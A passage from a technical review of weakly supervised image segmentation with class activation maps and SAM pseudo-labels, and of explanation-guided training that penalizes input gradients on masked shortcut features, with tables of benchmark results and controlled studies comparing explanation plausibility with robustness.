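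| Source of masks | Student network | Masks, training images (mIoU, %) | Student, validation images (mIoU, %) | Similar network trained on human outlines (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMs, Yang and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 77.6 |
| CAMs, Yang and colleagues | Swin | 78.5 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| SAM with image labels | DeepLabV2 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| SAM with points | DeepLabV2 | 71.7 | 69.0 | 76.4 |
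| SAM with boxes | DeepLabV2 | 91.5 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| Fine-tuned SAM, Colamonaco and colleagues | DeepLabV2 | 94.5 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Fine-tuned SAM, Colamonaco and colleagues | Mask2Former | 94.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

Student models made up much of the accuracy missing from the masks they were trained on. The masks that SAM produced from image labels scored 38 points below human outlines, but the student trained on them scored only about 5 points below one trained on human outlines. When SAM was prompted with boxes, the student did almost as well as one trained on human-drawn masks.

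However, more accurate masks did not always produce a better student. SAM's masks from points scored about 10 points higher than its masks from image labels, but the student trained on the masks from points scored 2 points lower. This may be because the kind of error matters more than the amount, although Colamonaco and colleagues do not break the errors down by type.

Some students outperformed networks trained on human outlines. Colamonaco and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the human outlines are imperfect and sometimes omit thin structures that SAM captures. That would explain better students, but if the validation outlines have similar faults, the scores would not fully reflect the improvement. Most of the enlarged training set comes from a separate annotation project, so its outlines may be rougher, which could also explain the result.

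Yang and colleagues also scored their CAM masks on validation images, so the masks and the students can be compared on the same split. The masks scored 76.4 percent, a ResNet-101 student 76.5 and a Swin student 81.4. These net gains of 0.1 and 5 points may understate how much the students corrected the masks' errors, because the method uses image labels to rule out absent classes when it makes masks, and the students segment new images without labels.

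None of these figures shows whether the students corrected the mislabeled water. Lee and colleagues used confusion ratios to compare methods of making masks, but they scored the trained networks by averaging over all classes. Testing the prediction that students clean up the edges but keep the mislabeled water would require confusion ratios for both the masks and the students' predictions on the same images.

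### Progress that disappeared under equal tuning

Benchmark scores can also exaggerate how well a method works without human outlines, because developers often use some outlines to choose its settings. Choe and colleagues studied this in object localization, a simpler task in which the method draws a box or mask around one kind of object per image. Papers from 2016 to 2019 had reported large gains over CAM. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, for example, the best reported score had risen from 49.4 to 62.3 percent.

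Most of the newer methods were designed to make CAM cover more of the object. Some hid random patches of the training images, or erased the features the classifier relied on most, so that it had to learn from other parts. These methods added new settings, such as how much to erase, and researchers chose some of those settings by checking results on the test images.

The choice of threshold alone could make methods appear to improve. Methods that erase features spread the map over a larger area, so a fixed threshold produces larger boxes than with plain CAM. But when Choe and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method, the difference largely disappeared.

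They then retested CAM and five later methods, giving each the same small set of images with human boxes or masks for tuning and the same budget of 30 random combinations of settings. They repeated this with three network designs on CUB, ImageNet and OpenImages. Averaged across all networks and datasets, CAM scored 63.8 percent, and the other five ranged from 1.1 points below it to 0.2 points above. The method that trains on masks made from its own activations scored lowest.

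Choe and colleagues also trained a simple localization model on the tuning images, using ten per class for ImageNet and five per class for the other two datasets.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | CUB (%) | OpenImages (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the center of the image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Model trained on the tuning images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

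The gain on CUB is unusually large because every image shows a bird, so five images for each of 200 species amount to 1,000 examples of the same task. The model needed eight to ten images per class to overtake CAM on ImageNet, but only one or two on the other two datasets. A developer who has a few outlines for tuning may therefore get better results by training on them. For a developer with no outlines, CAM is still better than guessing that the object is in the center of the image.

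Some later methods did improve on CAM. The network in *Counterfactual Co-occurring Learning for Bias Mitigation in Weakly-supervised Object Localization* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) splits an image's features into an object part and a background part. It combines the object part with backgrounds from other images and trains the classifier to give the same label, so that it learns not to predict "fish" from water. On CUB, the average score on a stricter measure of box accuracy rose from 61.1 percent for CAM to 70.2. On OpenImages, which has more varied scenes, the pixel score rose only from 63.2 to 65.4. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, without the equal tuning that Choe and colleagues imposed.

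### Whether co-occurrence errors persist

Average scores have risen since 2021. Lee and colleagues' result of 71.0 percent on PASCAL's validation images was the best at the time. Colamonaco and colleagues list two later methods that start from image labels and exceed 82 percent with Mask2Former, a newer segmentation network. The same network reaches 86.0 percent with human outlines. But mIoU is not very sensitive to errors in a single class. With 21 classes, a loss of 40 points on boats lowers the average by less than 2 points.

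Yang and colleagues separately scored the classes that often appear with a particular background, such as boats with the sea, trains with railways and birds with branches. ToCo, a 2023 method, had a mask mIoU of 72.3 percent over all classes but only 63.6 percent for this group. SeCo, a 2024 method, had a much smaller gap, with 73.6 percent over all classes and 73.2 percent for this group.

Yang and colleagues' own method trains the CAMs and the segmentation output on each other. The CAMs provide masks for training the segmentation part, and its predictions serve as targets for the CAMs. Without a specific remedy for co-occurring backgrounds, this arrangement scored 67.8 percent overall and 62.6 percent on the affected classes. The remedy uses maps from an earlier layer of the network, which retain more detail about edges, textures and colors, to separate objects from backgrounds. It raised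 the scores to 76.4 and 82.3 percent. Mutual training therefore left a large co-occurrence error, and removing it took extra information about object boundaries.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues trained otherwise similar classifiers with their CAMs pushed toward human outlines, predicted masks or random noise, or not pushed at all. Every classifier reached more than 97 percent precision, but the maps ranged from close to the true outlines to useless. A developer therefore can't tell from how well a classifier performs whether its heat maps are fit to serve as labels.

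Zhang and Hsu's smoke study shows how strongly objects can co-occur outside standard benchmarks. They trained classifiers on 2,488 images from an industrial area in the Netherlands, where smoke and chimneys nearly always appear together, and tested the classifiers' maps against expert outlines. Maps from a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored an IoU of 26.1 percent, while those from a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image more easily, scored 13.2 percent. The transformer's maps had sharper edges but often highlighted the background. The ResNet's maps located the smoke better but blurred its outline.

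An improved ResNet, which scored 33.6 percent, then served as a frozen teacher for the transformer. The transformer learned to match the teacher's features as well as to classify the images, and scored 47.4 percent. It outperformed its teacher apparently because it learned to locate objects without reproducing the teacher's blurred edges. Refinement raised the score to 52.9 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for a network trained on human outlines.

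The improvement is large, but two limitations make it hard to interpret. Zhang and Hsu compared many settings by IoU, and the only expert outlines they describe are those of the test images. This is the kind of hidden supervision Choe and colleagues criticized. Also, their evidence that the maps stopped highlighting chimneys consists of example images rather than a count of chimney pixels like the confusion ratio.

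Other recent methods use large pretrained models. One uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to suppress backgrounds that a developer describes in words. The developer must know which background is causing trouble, and CLIP must be able to recognize it. Zhang and Hsu tried various descriptions of smoke and found that CLIP could not reliably distinguish images with smoke from those without. *Literature Review on Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) still lists co-occurrence first among the problems with CAMs.

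SAM can supply accurate edges, but in its original form it does not label what it outlines. A common solution is to give each SAM region the class of the CAM mask that overlaps it most. This produces a precise outline of a boat if the CAM mask for "boat" covers the boat, but it can produce an equally precise outline of the water, labeled "boat", if the mask covers the water instead. Zhang and Zhang warn that such methods may amplify errors instead of correcting them. The neat edges also help errors pass as correct labels, because the mask looks hand-drawn.

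*Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) notes that methods that refine CAMs over several rounds can also favor common types of brain lesion and suppress rare ones. Tracking where each label came from can help limit the damage. The method in *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) trains on rough human masks, SAM masks and a teacher's pseudo-labels, and weights the last two separately in the loss. Where labels overlap, the human label takes precedence over SAM's, and SAM's over the teacher's.

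SAM 3, a newer version, accepts the name of an object as a prompt, so it doesn't need a CAM to find boats. *TAG* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined its errors on standard benchmarks and found that it usually outlined objects well but often misnamed them or missed them. In one image it outlined a cushion with 93 percent overlap but called it a pillow. On ADE20K, a benchmark of varied scenes, replacing SAM 3's class names with the correct ones raised mIoU by 47.2 points without changing any outlines. Giving it perfect outlines while keeping its own names lowered the score.

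Zhu and colleagues therefore used image labels to teach SAM 3 which objects were present, and relied on the pretrained model to outline them. In the older pipeline, image labels had to provide the location as well. The method raised mIoU by 20.8 points across three benchmarks with human labels and by 16.8 with labels from Qwen3.8, a language model that can process images. In the second version, Qwen3.8's mistakes can spread to SAM 3. Zhu and colleagues note that objects it wrongly labels as present can reinforce false detections, and they give less weight to its uncertain answers. If a model like Qwen3.8 associates water with boats, the likely error is labeling a boat that isn't there, rather than an outline that extends into the water.

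Giving less weight to uncertain labels helps only if the teacher's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy. *CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026) tested this with teachers built on DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. These teachers learned from a small set of human outlines instead of heat maps, then labeled more images for a student. On PASCAL, 98 percent of pixels had a confidence of at least 0.95, compared with 53 percent for an older ResNet-50 teacher. With a strict cutoff at 0.95, the student reached an mIoU of 87.4 percent. A looser cutoff that adapted to the teacher's confidence admitted more wrong labels, and the student reached 82.3 percent.

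On ADE20K, Tarubinga found that 98.4 percent of the teacher's confident labels were correct on images used for training, but only 89.3 percent were correct on labeled images it had not trained on. A developer who checked the teacher only against its training data would have estimated an error rate of 1.6 percent, when the rate on new images was 10.7 percent.

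## Training a model by penalizing its explanations

Explanation-guided training adds a loss on the model's own attributions so that the model relies on different input features to make its predictions. The targets are still the ordinary labels, whereas in segmentation a student model is trained to reproduce a heat map. Most later work builds on the version of explanation-guided training that Ross and colleagues introduced.

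### The loss

Someone who knows the task supplies a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. Let ŷ_nk be the model's probability for class k, let y_nk be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let θ stand for the model's parameters. The loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The prediction loss, on the left, is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The explanation loss, in the middle, takes the derivative of the log probabilities with respect to each input feature and squares it wherever the mask is 1. These derivatives are input gradients, like those in Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps. The remaining term is weight decay, a standard penalty that makes the model smoother by discouraging large parameters.

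The explanation loss works because small changes in a feature with zero gradient have almost no effect on the output. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant features instead. They decided against it because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when an example is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

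Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, but here the held-out data often contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the prediction and explanation losses are about the same size, which happened at 1,000 in most of their experiments. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference. A much larger value made the explanation loss outweigh the prediction loss, and the model predicted no better than chance.

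For example, a model might compute a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from a real cue x₁ and a shortcut x₂, then convert it to a probability p = σ(s) of class 1. In training, both features are 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0, so the score depends on the weights only through their sum, w₁ + w₂, and the model can't learn from the labels which feature matters. The mask marks x₂ as irrelevant. The gradient of the score with respect to the features is (w₁, w₂), so a squared penalty on its masked component adds λw₂² to the loss for each example.

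| Weights (w₁, w₂) | p for a training example (1, 1) | Penalty | p with the shortcut reversed (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.98 | 9λ | 0.12 |
| (3, 1) | 0.98 | λ | 0.88 |
| (4, 0) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

The correct answer is class 1 in every case. All three models fit the training data equally well, but the penalty favors the ones that still work when the shortcut fails. (Using log probabilities, as Ross and colleagues do, multiplies each of these penalties by 0.93.)

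Weight decay alone would settle on (2, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares. If β is the strength of weight decay and the weights still add up to 4, minimizing λw₂² + β(w₁² + w₂²) gives

w₂ = 4β / (λ + 2β)

Increasing λ from 0 to 18β reduces the shortcut's weight from 2 to 0.2, so the penalty does not fully eliminate the model's reliance on it.

### The decoy digits

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They put a 4 × 4 pixel gray square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for digit y, so a 3 always came with a shade of 180 and a 7 with 80. In the test images, the shade was random.

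On the original digits, their small network scored 98 percent in training and 96 percent on test images. With the squares added, training accuracy rose to 99.6 percent and test accuracy fell to 55 percent. In one case, the gradients showed that the network had misclassified a 7 as a 3 because of the square. When the researchers masked the squares and added the explanation loss, test accuracy returned to its level on the original digits.

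A similar result came from a table of measurements in which flower data and tumor data each predicted the label. Removing the flower data at test time lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92 to 81 percent, but made almost no difference to the accuracy of a network trained with a penalty on those features.

Both tests gave the method favorable conditions, because the researchers had planted the shortcut and could mask it exactly. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues repeated the digit test with another network in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022). The penalty raised accuracy from 78.9 to 98.8 percent on the digits, and from 58.3 to 89.4 percent on pictures of clothing with the same kind of square.

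They did not have the same success with ISIC19, a collection of real skin photographs, some of which include colored patches beside the lesion. Masking the patches changed the heat maps but left test accuracy at about 88 percent. In some photographs the new maps highlighted dark corners, a possible shortcut that nobody had masked, so penalizing one wrong cue doesn't ensure that a model will use the right one.

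### Finding another explanation without a mask

When nobody knows which features to mask, Ross and colleagues let each model's gradients supply the mask for the next. They call this "find another explanation":

A₀ = 0; A₁ = M(θ₀); A₂ = A₁ ∪ M(θ₁); and so on

θ₀ is a model trained without a mask, and θ₁ is one trained with mask A₁. M marks every feature whose gradient is at least some fraction, often 0.67, of the largest gradient. At 0.67, it typically marked 2 to 5 percent of the gradient's entries.

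"Right for the Right Reasons" trained a series of models, penalizing each for relying on the features that earlier ones had used. The first test used tiny images that either of two rules could classify perfectly: whether the four corners were the same color, or whether the three pixels at the top middle were all different colors. Ordinary training found the corner rule every time. The second model found the other rule, and the third, penalized for using either, did no better than guessing. On the decoy digits, the second model recovered the original accuracy even though no one had marked the squares. By the last round, however, some models were using the squares again.

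The procedure finds different rules but can't rank them. It worked on the digits because the first model relied on the shortcut, the square. If that model had relied on the shape of the digit, the penalty would have pushed the next model toward the square. Ross and colleagues therefore propose having an expert choose from the full set of models.

Training models one after another, with a mask that penalizes each for using features earlier models relied on, can also fail to find a second rule. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives an example with two features, either of which separates the classes. The first model uses both, so the mask covers both and leaves no feature for a second model to use. Ross instead trains several models at once and penalizes the similarity between each pair's input gradients, v and w, measured by (v·w)² / (‖v‖²‖w‖²).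 This penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. In the example, training with it produced one model for each feature.

### What happens between the training points

A gradient describes a model only in the immediate neighborhood of one input. Suppose a shortcut x₂ is 0 in every training example of one class and 1 in every example of the other. The function

g(x₂) = 3x₂² − 2x₂³

rises from 0 to 1 between those points, so it separates the classes by the shortcut alone. Its derivative, 6x₂ − 6x₂², is zero at both points. The explanation loss is therefore zero for a model that relies completely on the shortcut.

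*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows a milder version of this in a small network with two features. The boundary between the classes ignored the shortcut near each training point but curved with it elsewhere, and strong weight decay straightened it. The paper also proves, for a standard family of smooth random functions, that the output can still change with the shortcut when the gradient is fixed to zero at the training points, unless the functions vary slowly everywhere.

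The trouble with smoothing is that weight decay can't distinguish the shortcut from the real cue, so it weakens the model's response to both. Heo and colleagues instead train the model to give the right answer even when the masked features change:

task loss + α × the largest loss over changes of up to κ in the masked features

Finding the largest loss exactly is usually impractical, so it is approximated by trying random changes, searching for damaging ones, or using interval arithmetic, which calculates a guaranteed range for the output.

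Training with random changes works less well when there are many irrelevant features. In one example, D shortcut features match the label exactly and one real cue matches it with noise of variance 1/K. The training gives the real cue a weight of K / (K + D). With K = 10, the weight is 0.5 for 10 shortcut features and 0.1 for 90. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining random changes with the gradient penalty.

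Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a whole neighborhood:

task loss + λ × max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ξ is a change to the masked features. If the slope is at most δ throughout a distance r, the output can change by at most δr over that distance. For the function g above, any ε greater than 0.5 includes the midpoint, where the slope is 1.5, so the penalty is no longer zero.

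They also approximate the maximum using random sampling, a directed search, and interval arithmetic. The first two can miss the steepest point, and the third gives an upper limit that may be too high. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group of test images or texts it handles worst.

| Training method | Decoy digits (%) | Decoy skin images (%) | Decoy film reviews (%) | Real skin images (%) | Plant images (%) |
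|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 22 | 48 | 0 | 52 | 53 |
| Gradient penalty | 85 | 68 | 65 | 63 | 65 |
| Heo and colleagues, combined | 88 | 70 | – | 71 | 76 |
| Ghitu and colleagues, sampling | 89 | 69 | 74 | 78 | 66 |
| Ghitu and colleagues, search | 90 | 70 | 83 | 67 | 79 |
| Ghitu and colleagues, intervals | 95 | 78 | – | 72 | 82 |

The interval version has results on four of the five datasets. It did best on three and came second on the fourth, the real skin images. Results on the real images are less certain than those on the decoys. On the plant images, scores for the original method, the gradient penalty, had a standard deviation of about 21 points across runs. On the real skin images, the gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy across groups from 82 to 73 percent. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalized model had become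 insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch. Their sampling version raised the average to 87 percent.

A gradient penalty can also fail to help when the training set is small. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained networks to tell drawings of foxes, with triangular heads, from drawings of cats, with round ones, and tested them on plain triangles and circles. With 100 training images, evenly split between the classes, networks trained on labels alone averaged 62 percent accuracy, and those trained with the gradient penalty averaged 61 percent. Tao and Shokri suggest that the label loss and the penalty can pull the parameters in opposite directions. Their own method reached 81 percent by alternating between learning the labels and matching the network's internal features to those it computes from the marked region alone.

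### Coarse, incomplete and wrong masks

If the person drawing the mask in the two-feature model marks the real cue instead of the shortcut, the penalty becomes λw₁² and the best weights approach (0, 4). The probability for a training example is still 0.98, but it falls to 0.02 when the shortcut is reversed. Neither the training loss nor a test set containing the same shortcut would reveal the mistake. If the mask covers both features, the penalty acts as extra weight decay and favors neither.

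Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny colored images that could be classified by either of two rules, one of which used the corners. With a mask over everything except the corners, the network reached 95 percent accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Masking the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough, since the network had to learn the other rule, which may be harder because it allows more color combinations.

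Ghitu and colleagues deliberately damaged their masks for the decoy digits and decoy skin images. Enlarging the masks lowered accuracy the most, because the larger area included parts of the digit or lesion. Moving them also lowered accuracy, especially when the masks were large. Shrinking them had little effect. The researchers conclude that developers should prioritize the quality of masks over their number.

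The evidence on missing masks is harder to interpret. As Ghitu and colleagues removed masks, the original gradient penalty lost accuracy quickly, while their interval version stayed accurate as long as some masks remained. But they reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks that remained. When they had left it unchanged, every method that used weight decay scored about the same regardless of the number of masks. They suspect weight decay accounts for much of what earlier methods achieved. The interval version used no weight decay, so the reduction doesn't affect its result.

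Friedrich and colleagues compared correct masks with masks that covered only part of the square and with arbitrary ones. For the gradient penalty, the gains in test accuracy were:

- 19.9 points on digits and 31.1 on clothing with correct masks
- 19.6 and 24.2 points with incomplete masks
- 3.3 and 1.4 points with arbitrary masks

The success of incomplete masks is surprising because the unmasked part of the square has the same shade and would work equally well as a shortcut. A plausible reason is that a network can't easily treat two similar halves differently, as with the half-outlined tumors. A shortcut made of separate parts might survive an incomplete mask more easily.

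CDEP, another method in the comparison, penalizes a different kind of attribution. Its accuracy on digits rose 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so the improvement evidently had little to do with where the masks were. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a mask was right, unless the developer also tries a deliberately wrong one.

Medical images rarely come with exact masks. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) used chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn rough boxes. The boxes often contain healthy tissue and sometimes leave out part of the disease. The explanation loss was the share of the brightest half of the Grad-CAM map that fell outside the boxes, so a model could minimize it without highlighting a whole box. The loss would still discourage reliance on any sign of disease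 that the radiologist had left out.

They trained 224 models, covering seven diseases, eight losses and four penalty strengths. As the penalty got stronger, median accuracy hardly changed, but mean accuracy fell slightly and the results varied more, so a strong penalty hurt some models while having little effect on most. Stronger penalties also put more of the map's total brightness inside the boxes but left more boxes without any highlighting.

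The loss was meant to increase the share of the brightest half that lay inside the boxes, but that share fell as the penalty grew. One possible reason is that the loss, as defined, counts pixels above a cutoff. Small changes to the network usually leave this count unchanged, so the loss provides little gradient for training.

*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) averages the penalty within each abnormality before averaging across abnormalities, so that common findings don't dominate. This also gives more weight to mistakes in the masks for rare abnormalities. If one abnormality has 1,000 annotated images and another has 10, a mistake in a mask for the rarer one counts 100 times as much. Masks from a general segmentation model are cheaper than a radiologist's, but *From Attribution to Action* (2025) warns that they may include irrelevant regions because such a model isn't designed for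 the prediction task.

### Penalties that need no pixel mask

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) replaces the mask with a second classifier that learns to predict the suspected shortcut, such as the background behind a dog, while the main classifier learns the breed. The loss penalizes overlap between the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps. This requires a label for each image's background but no outlines.

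On a hard synthetic test with changing backgrounds, the new method's worst-group accuracy was 66 percent, compared with 55 percent for the best earlier method tested. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds, its best version scored 87.5 percent. Ordinary training scored 23.7 percent, but GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst group without using heat maps, scored 86.0 percent. The new method and GroupDRO both sampled all groups equally, which probably explains most of the gain over ordinary training.

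The second classifier can also be wrong about where the shortcut is. If it learned to recognize water by the boats on it, its map would highlight the boats, and the penalty would discourage the boat classifier from relying on the boats themselves.

Masking pixels also requires the shortcut to have a location in the image, which a color cast, for example, does not have. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) instead marks a direction v in the model's activations. The penalty is the average of ν(z, v)², where z is the activation vector and ν(z, v) measures how much the concept in that direction affects the output. The model may still represent the concept, as long as its answer doesn't depend on it.

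They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image, so the labels alone could not separate the two. Worst-group accuracy reached the highest level they considered attainable. On a set of chest X-rays with a similar confound, they used SAE features to choose automatically which concepts to penalize. This removes the need to draw masks, but if the automated step misclassifies a sign of disease as a shortcut, the penalty will train the model to ignore that sign.

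## Controlled tests of whether better explanations mean different behavior

An explanation loss acts directly on a model's attributions, but developers also use it to change the model's behavior. Researchers measure these two effects separately. They compare the attributions with regions that people marked, which measures plausibility, and they test the model on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Several groups have done both since 2019 and have often found that one result improved without the other.

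### Chest X-rays and the "red herring"

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, planted shortcuts in two chest X-ray datasets. In the training data for detecting an enlarged heart, 90 percent of the sick patients came from one of the two imaging sites. In the training data for detecting pneumonia, 90 percent of the sick patients had X-rays taken from one of the two viewing directions. The researchers reversed both patterns in the test data.

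The study compared ordinary training with several methods that use a mask of the relevant region. One method trains on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. Another, activation matching, penalizes differences between the network's activations for an image and for its shuffled version. GradMask and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues discourage large gradients outside the mask. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) and the overlap (IoU) between the gradient maps and the masks. An AUC of 1 means that every sick patient is ranked above every healthy one, and 0.5 is the result expected from guessing.

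| Training method | AUC, site shortcut | Overlap, site shortcut | AUC, view shortcut | Overlap, view shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With the view shortcut, activation matching had the highest AUC even though its maps overlapped the masks slightly less than the ordinary network's did. GradMask had the most plausible maps but did no better than guessing, so a developer choosing between the two methods by their heat maps would have wrongly picked GradMask.

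The two measures did rise together in a simpler test with drawings of crosses, where the shortcut was a box in a bottom corner. But networks trained with a shuffled background classified new images well even though their maps still highlighted the box. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask also respond to similar shapes outside it. A bright region on a map is therefore weak evidence that a network learned a shortcut there.

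The datasets were small and had strong shortcuts, and results for some methods varied a lot between runs. The methods also reduced performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On pneumonia images without the planted pattern, activation matching lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

### Irrelevant cues that helped as much as relevant ones

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. Such models often make little use of the picture and give the answer that was most common for similar questions in training. The VQA-CPv2 benchmark exposes this because the common answers differ between its training and test sets. Two methods that train a model to respond more strongly to the regions of the picture that people consider relevant, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this benchmark by 8 to 10 points.

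Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with irrelevant and random regions. The original model scored 40.1 percent. HINT scored 48.2 percent with relevant regions, 48.0 percent with irrelevant ones and 48.1 percent with random ones. SCR's scores were just as close, between 49.1 and 49.2 percent.

The proposed explanation is that the extra loss makes the model forget the common answers from training, whichever regions the loss points to. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84 percent to between 70 and 76 percent. A test of this explanation replaced the cues with a loss that pushes the score of every possible answer toward zero. Test accuracy reached 48.9 percent when this loss was applied to a fixed 1 percent of the training data. On a related dataset where the common answers are the same in training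 and testing, forgetting them doesn't help, and HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent.

Training on relevant cues affected the explanations somewhat. When these models answered correctly, they were more likely than the others to respond most strongly to a relevant region. But they did so for only 30 percent of correct answers with HINT and 20 percent with SCR, and they were no more accurate than models trained on random cues.

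In a later study, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) dispute how much this shows about the methods themselves. They point out that these models work from an imperfect summary of the picture, which often lacks the object the question is about. So a cue can direct the model to a region that contains no useful information. When they corrected for this, the methods were much more effective.

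### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) adopted random cues as a standard check and found a method that passed it. The method, also called VisFIS, adds four objectives to the usual loss. Two act on the model's attributions, and two train the model on pictures with either the irrelevant or the relevant regions removed. It raised accuracy from 36.8 to 43.8 percent on computer-generated scenes with exact masks and test questions whose common answers had shifted. With random masks, accuracy fell to 33.3 percent. Some of the gain was possible without human marks, since training on random parts of each picture reached 39.1 percent.

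Ying and colleagues then examined about 4 million predictions to see when plausible explanations accompany correct answers. They measured faithfulness by removing the regions an explanation highlighted, or keeping only those regions, and recording how the model's confidence changed. Among the most faithful explanations, answers were right about 90 percent of the time when the explanation agreed best with the human marks and about 12.5 percent of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement made almost no difference to accuracy.

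Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that making a faithful explanation more plausible will correct the answer. Their results also give reason for caution, because the full method had the highest accuracy even though its explanations agreed less with the human marks (rank correlation 0.23) than those of the model trained on labels alone (0.29).

Text classifiers show more clearly how a model can satisfy an explanation loss without changing what it relies on. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The explanation loss pushed the top layer's attention weights, which control how much that layer draws on each word, toward words that people had marked. They scored plausibility from 0 to 100, where 100 means every marked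 word ranks above every unmarked one.

The score for top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Scores for four of the five other attribution methods tested changed by less than half a point, and the fifth rose by 5.5. In a layer-by-layer comparison, only the top layer had changed. The model could still use unmarked words in lower layers, where the loss did not measure attention. Average accuracy on reviews from other sources still rose slightly, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the trained attribution would have concluded that the method worked as intended.

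Ferreira and colleagues could make the model rely on the marked words by applying the loss to attention across all layers and requiring that loss to be nearly as low as possible. Other attribution methods also showed the change, with one method's score rising from 57.5 to 81.3. But the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp reviews, and performance fell on the other outside datasets too. A classifier may need more than the words people mark as reasons. This test used one model and one task, so the size of the trade-off could differ elsewhere.

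### Three kinds of planted shortcut

VisFIS did not establish which of its objectives change behavior and which mainly change explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues separated the two effects in a 2026 experiment with images of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They placed each item at a random position, size and angle, and knew its exact outline. The data had ten classes, and each version had 20,000 training images. They tested two models, a ResNet18 (a convolutional network) trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

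| Objective | What training encourages | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The right answer when only the clothing remains | Cross-entropy between f(x_obj) and the label |
| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all classes when a disk covers the clothing | Divergence of f(x_bg) from equal probabilities |
| Invariance | No attribution outside the clothing | Sum of attribution outside the mask |
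| Alignment | An attribution map that matches the outline | 1 − cosine similarity of map and mask |

Here x_obj is the image with everything except the clothing replaced by an average background, and x_bg is the image with the clothing covered. Sufficiency and uncertainty use the mask to change the training images. Invariance and alignment use it to constrain input gradients, much like the penalties of Ross and colleagues.

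Invariance and alignment, which constrain attributions, raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on test images with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency, which trains on the cut-out clothing, had a smaller effect on the attribution maps but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, three times as much as the other two methods. Attribution share and accuracy are on different scales, so the 14-point and 1.6-point gains can't be compared directly.

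Dembinsky and colleagues tried five strengths for each objective and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the randomized test images, which tends to overstate every method's gain. Even so, constraining attributions helped little.

Gains were largest where the shortcut was strongest and negligible on images without a shortcut. Accuracy often fell on test images where the shortcut still worked as it had in training, as expected when a network stops using it. The transformer showed similar results, but its gains were smaller because it was more accurate to begin with.

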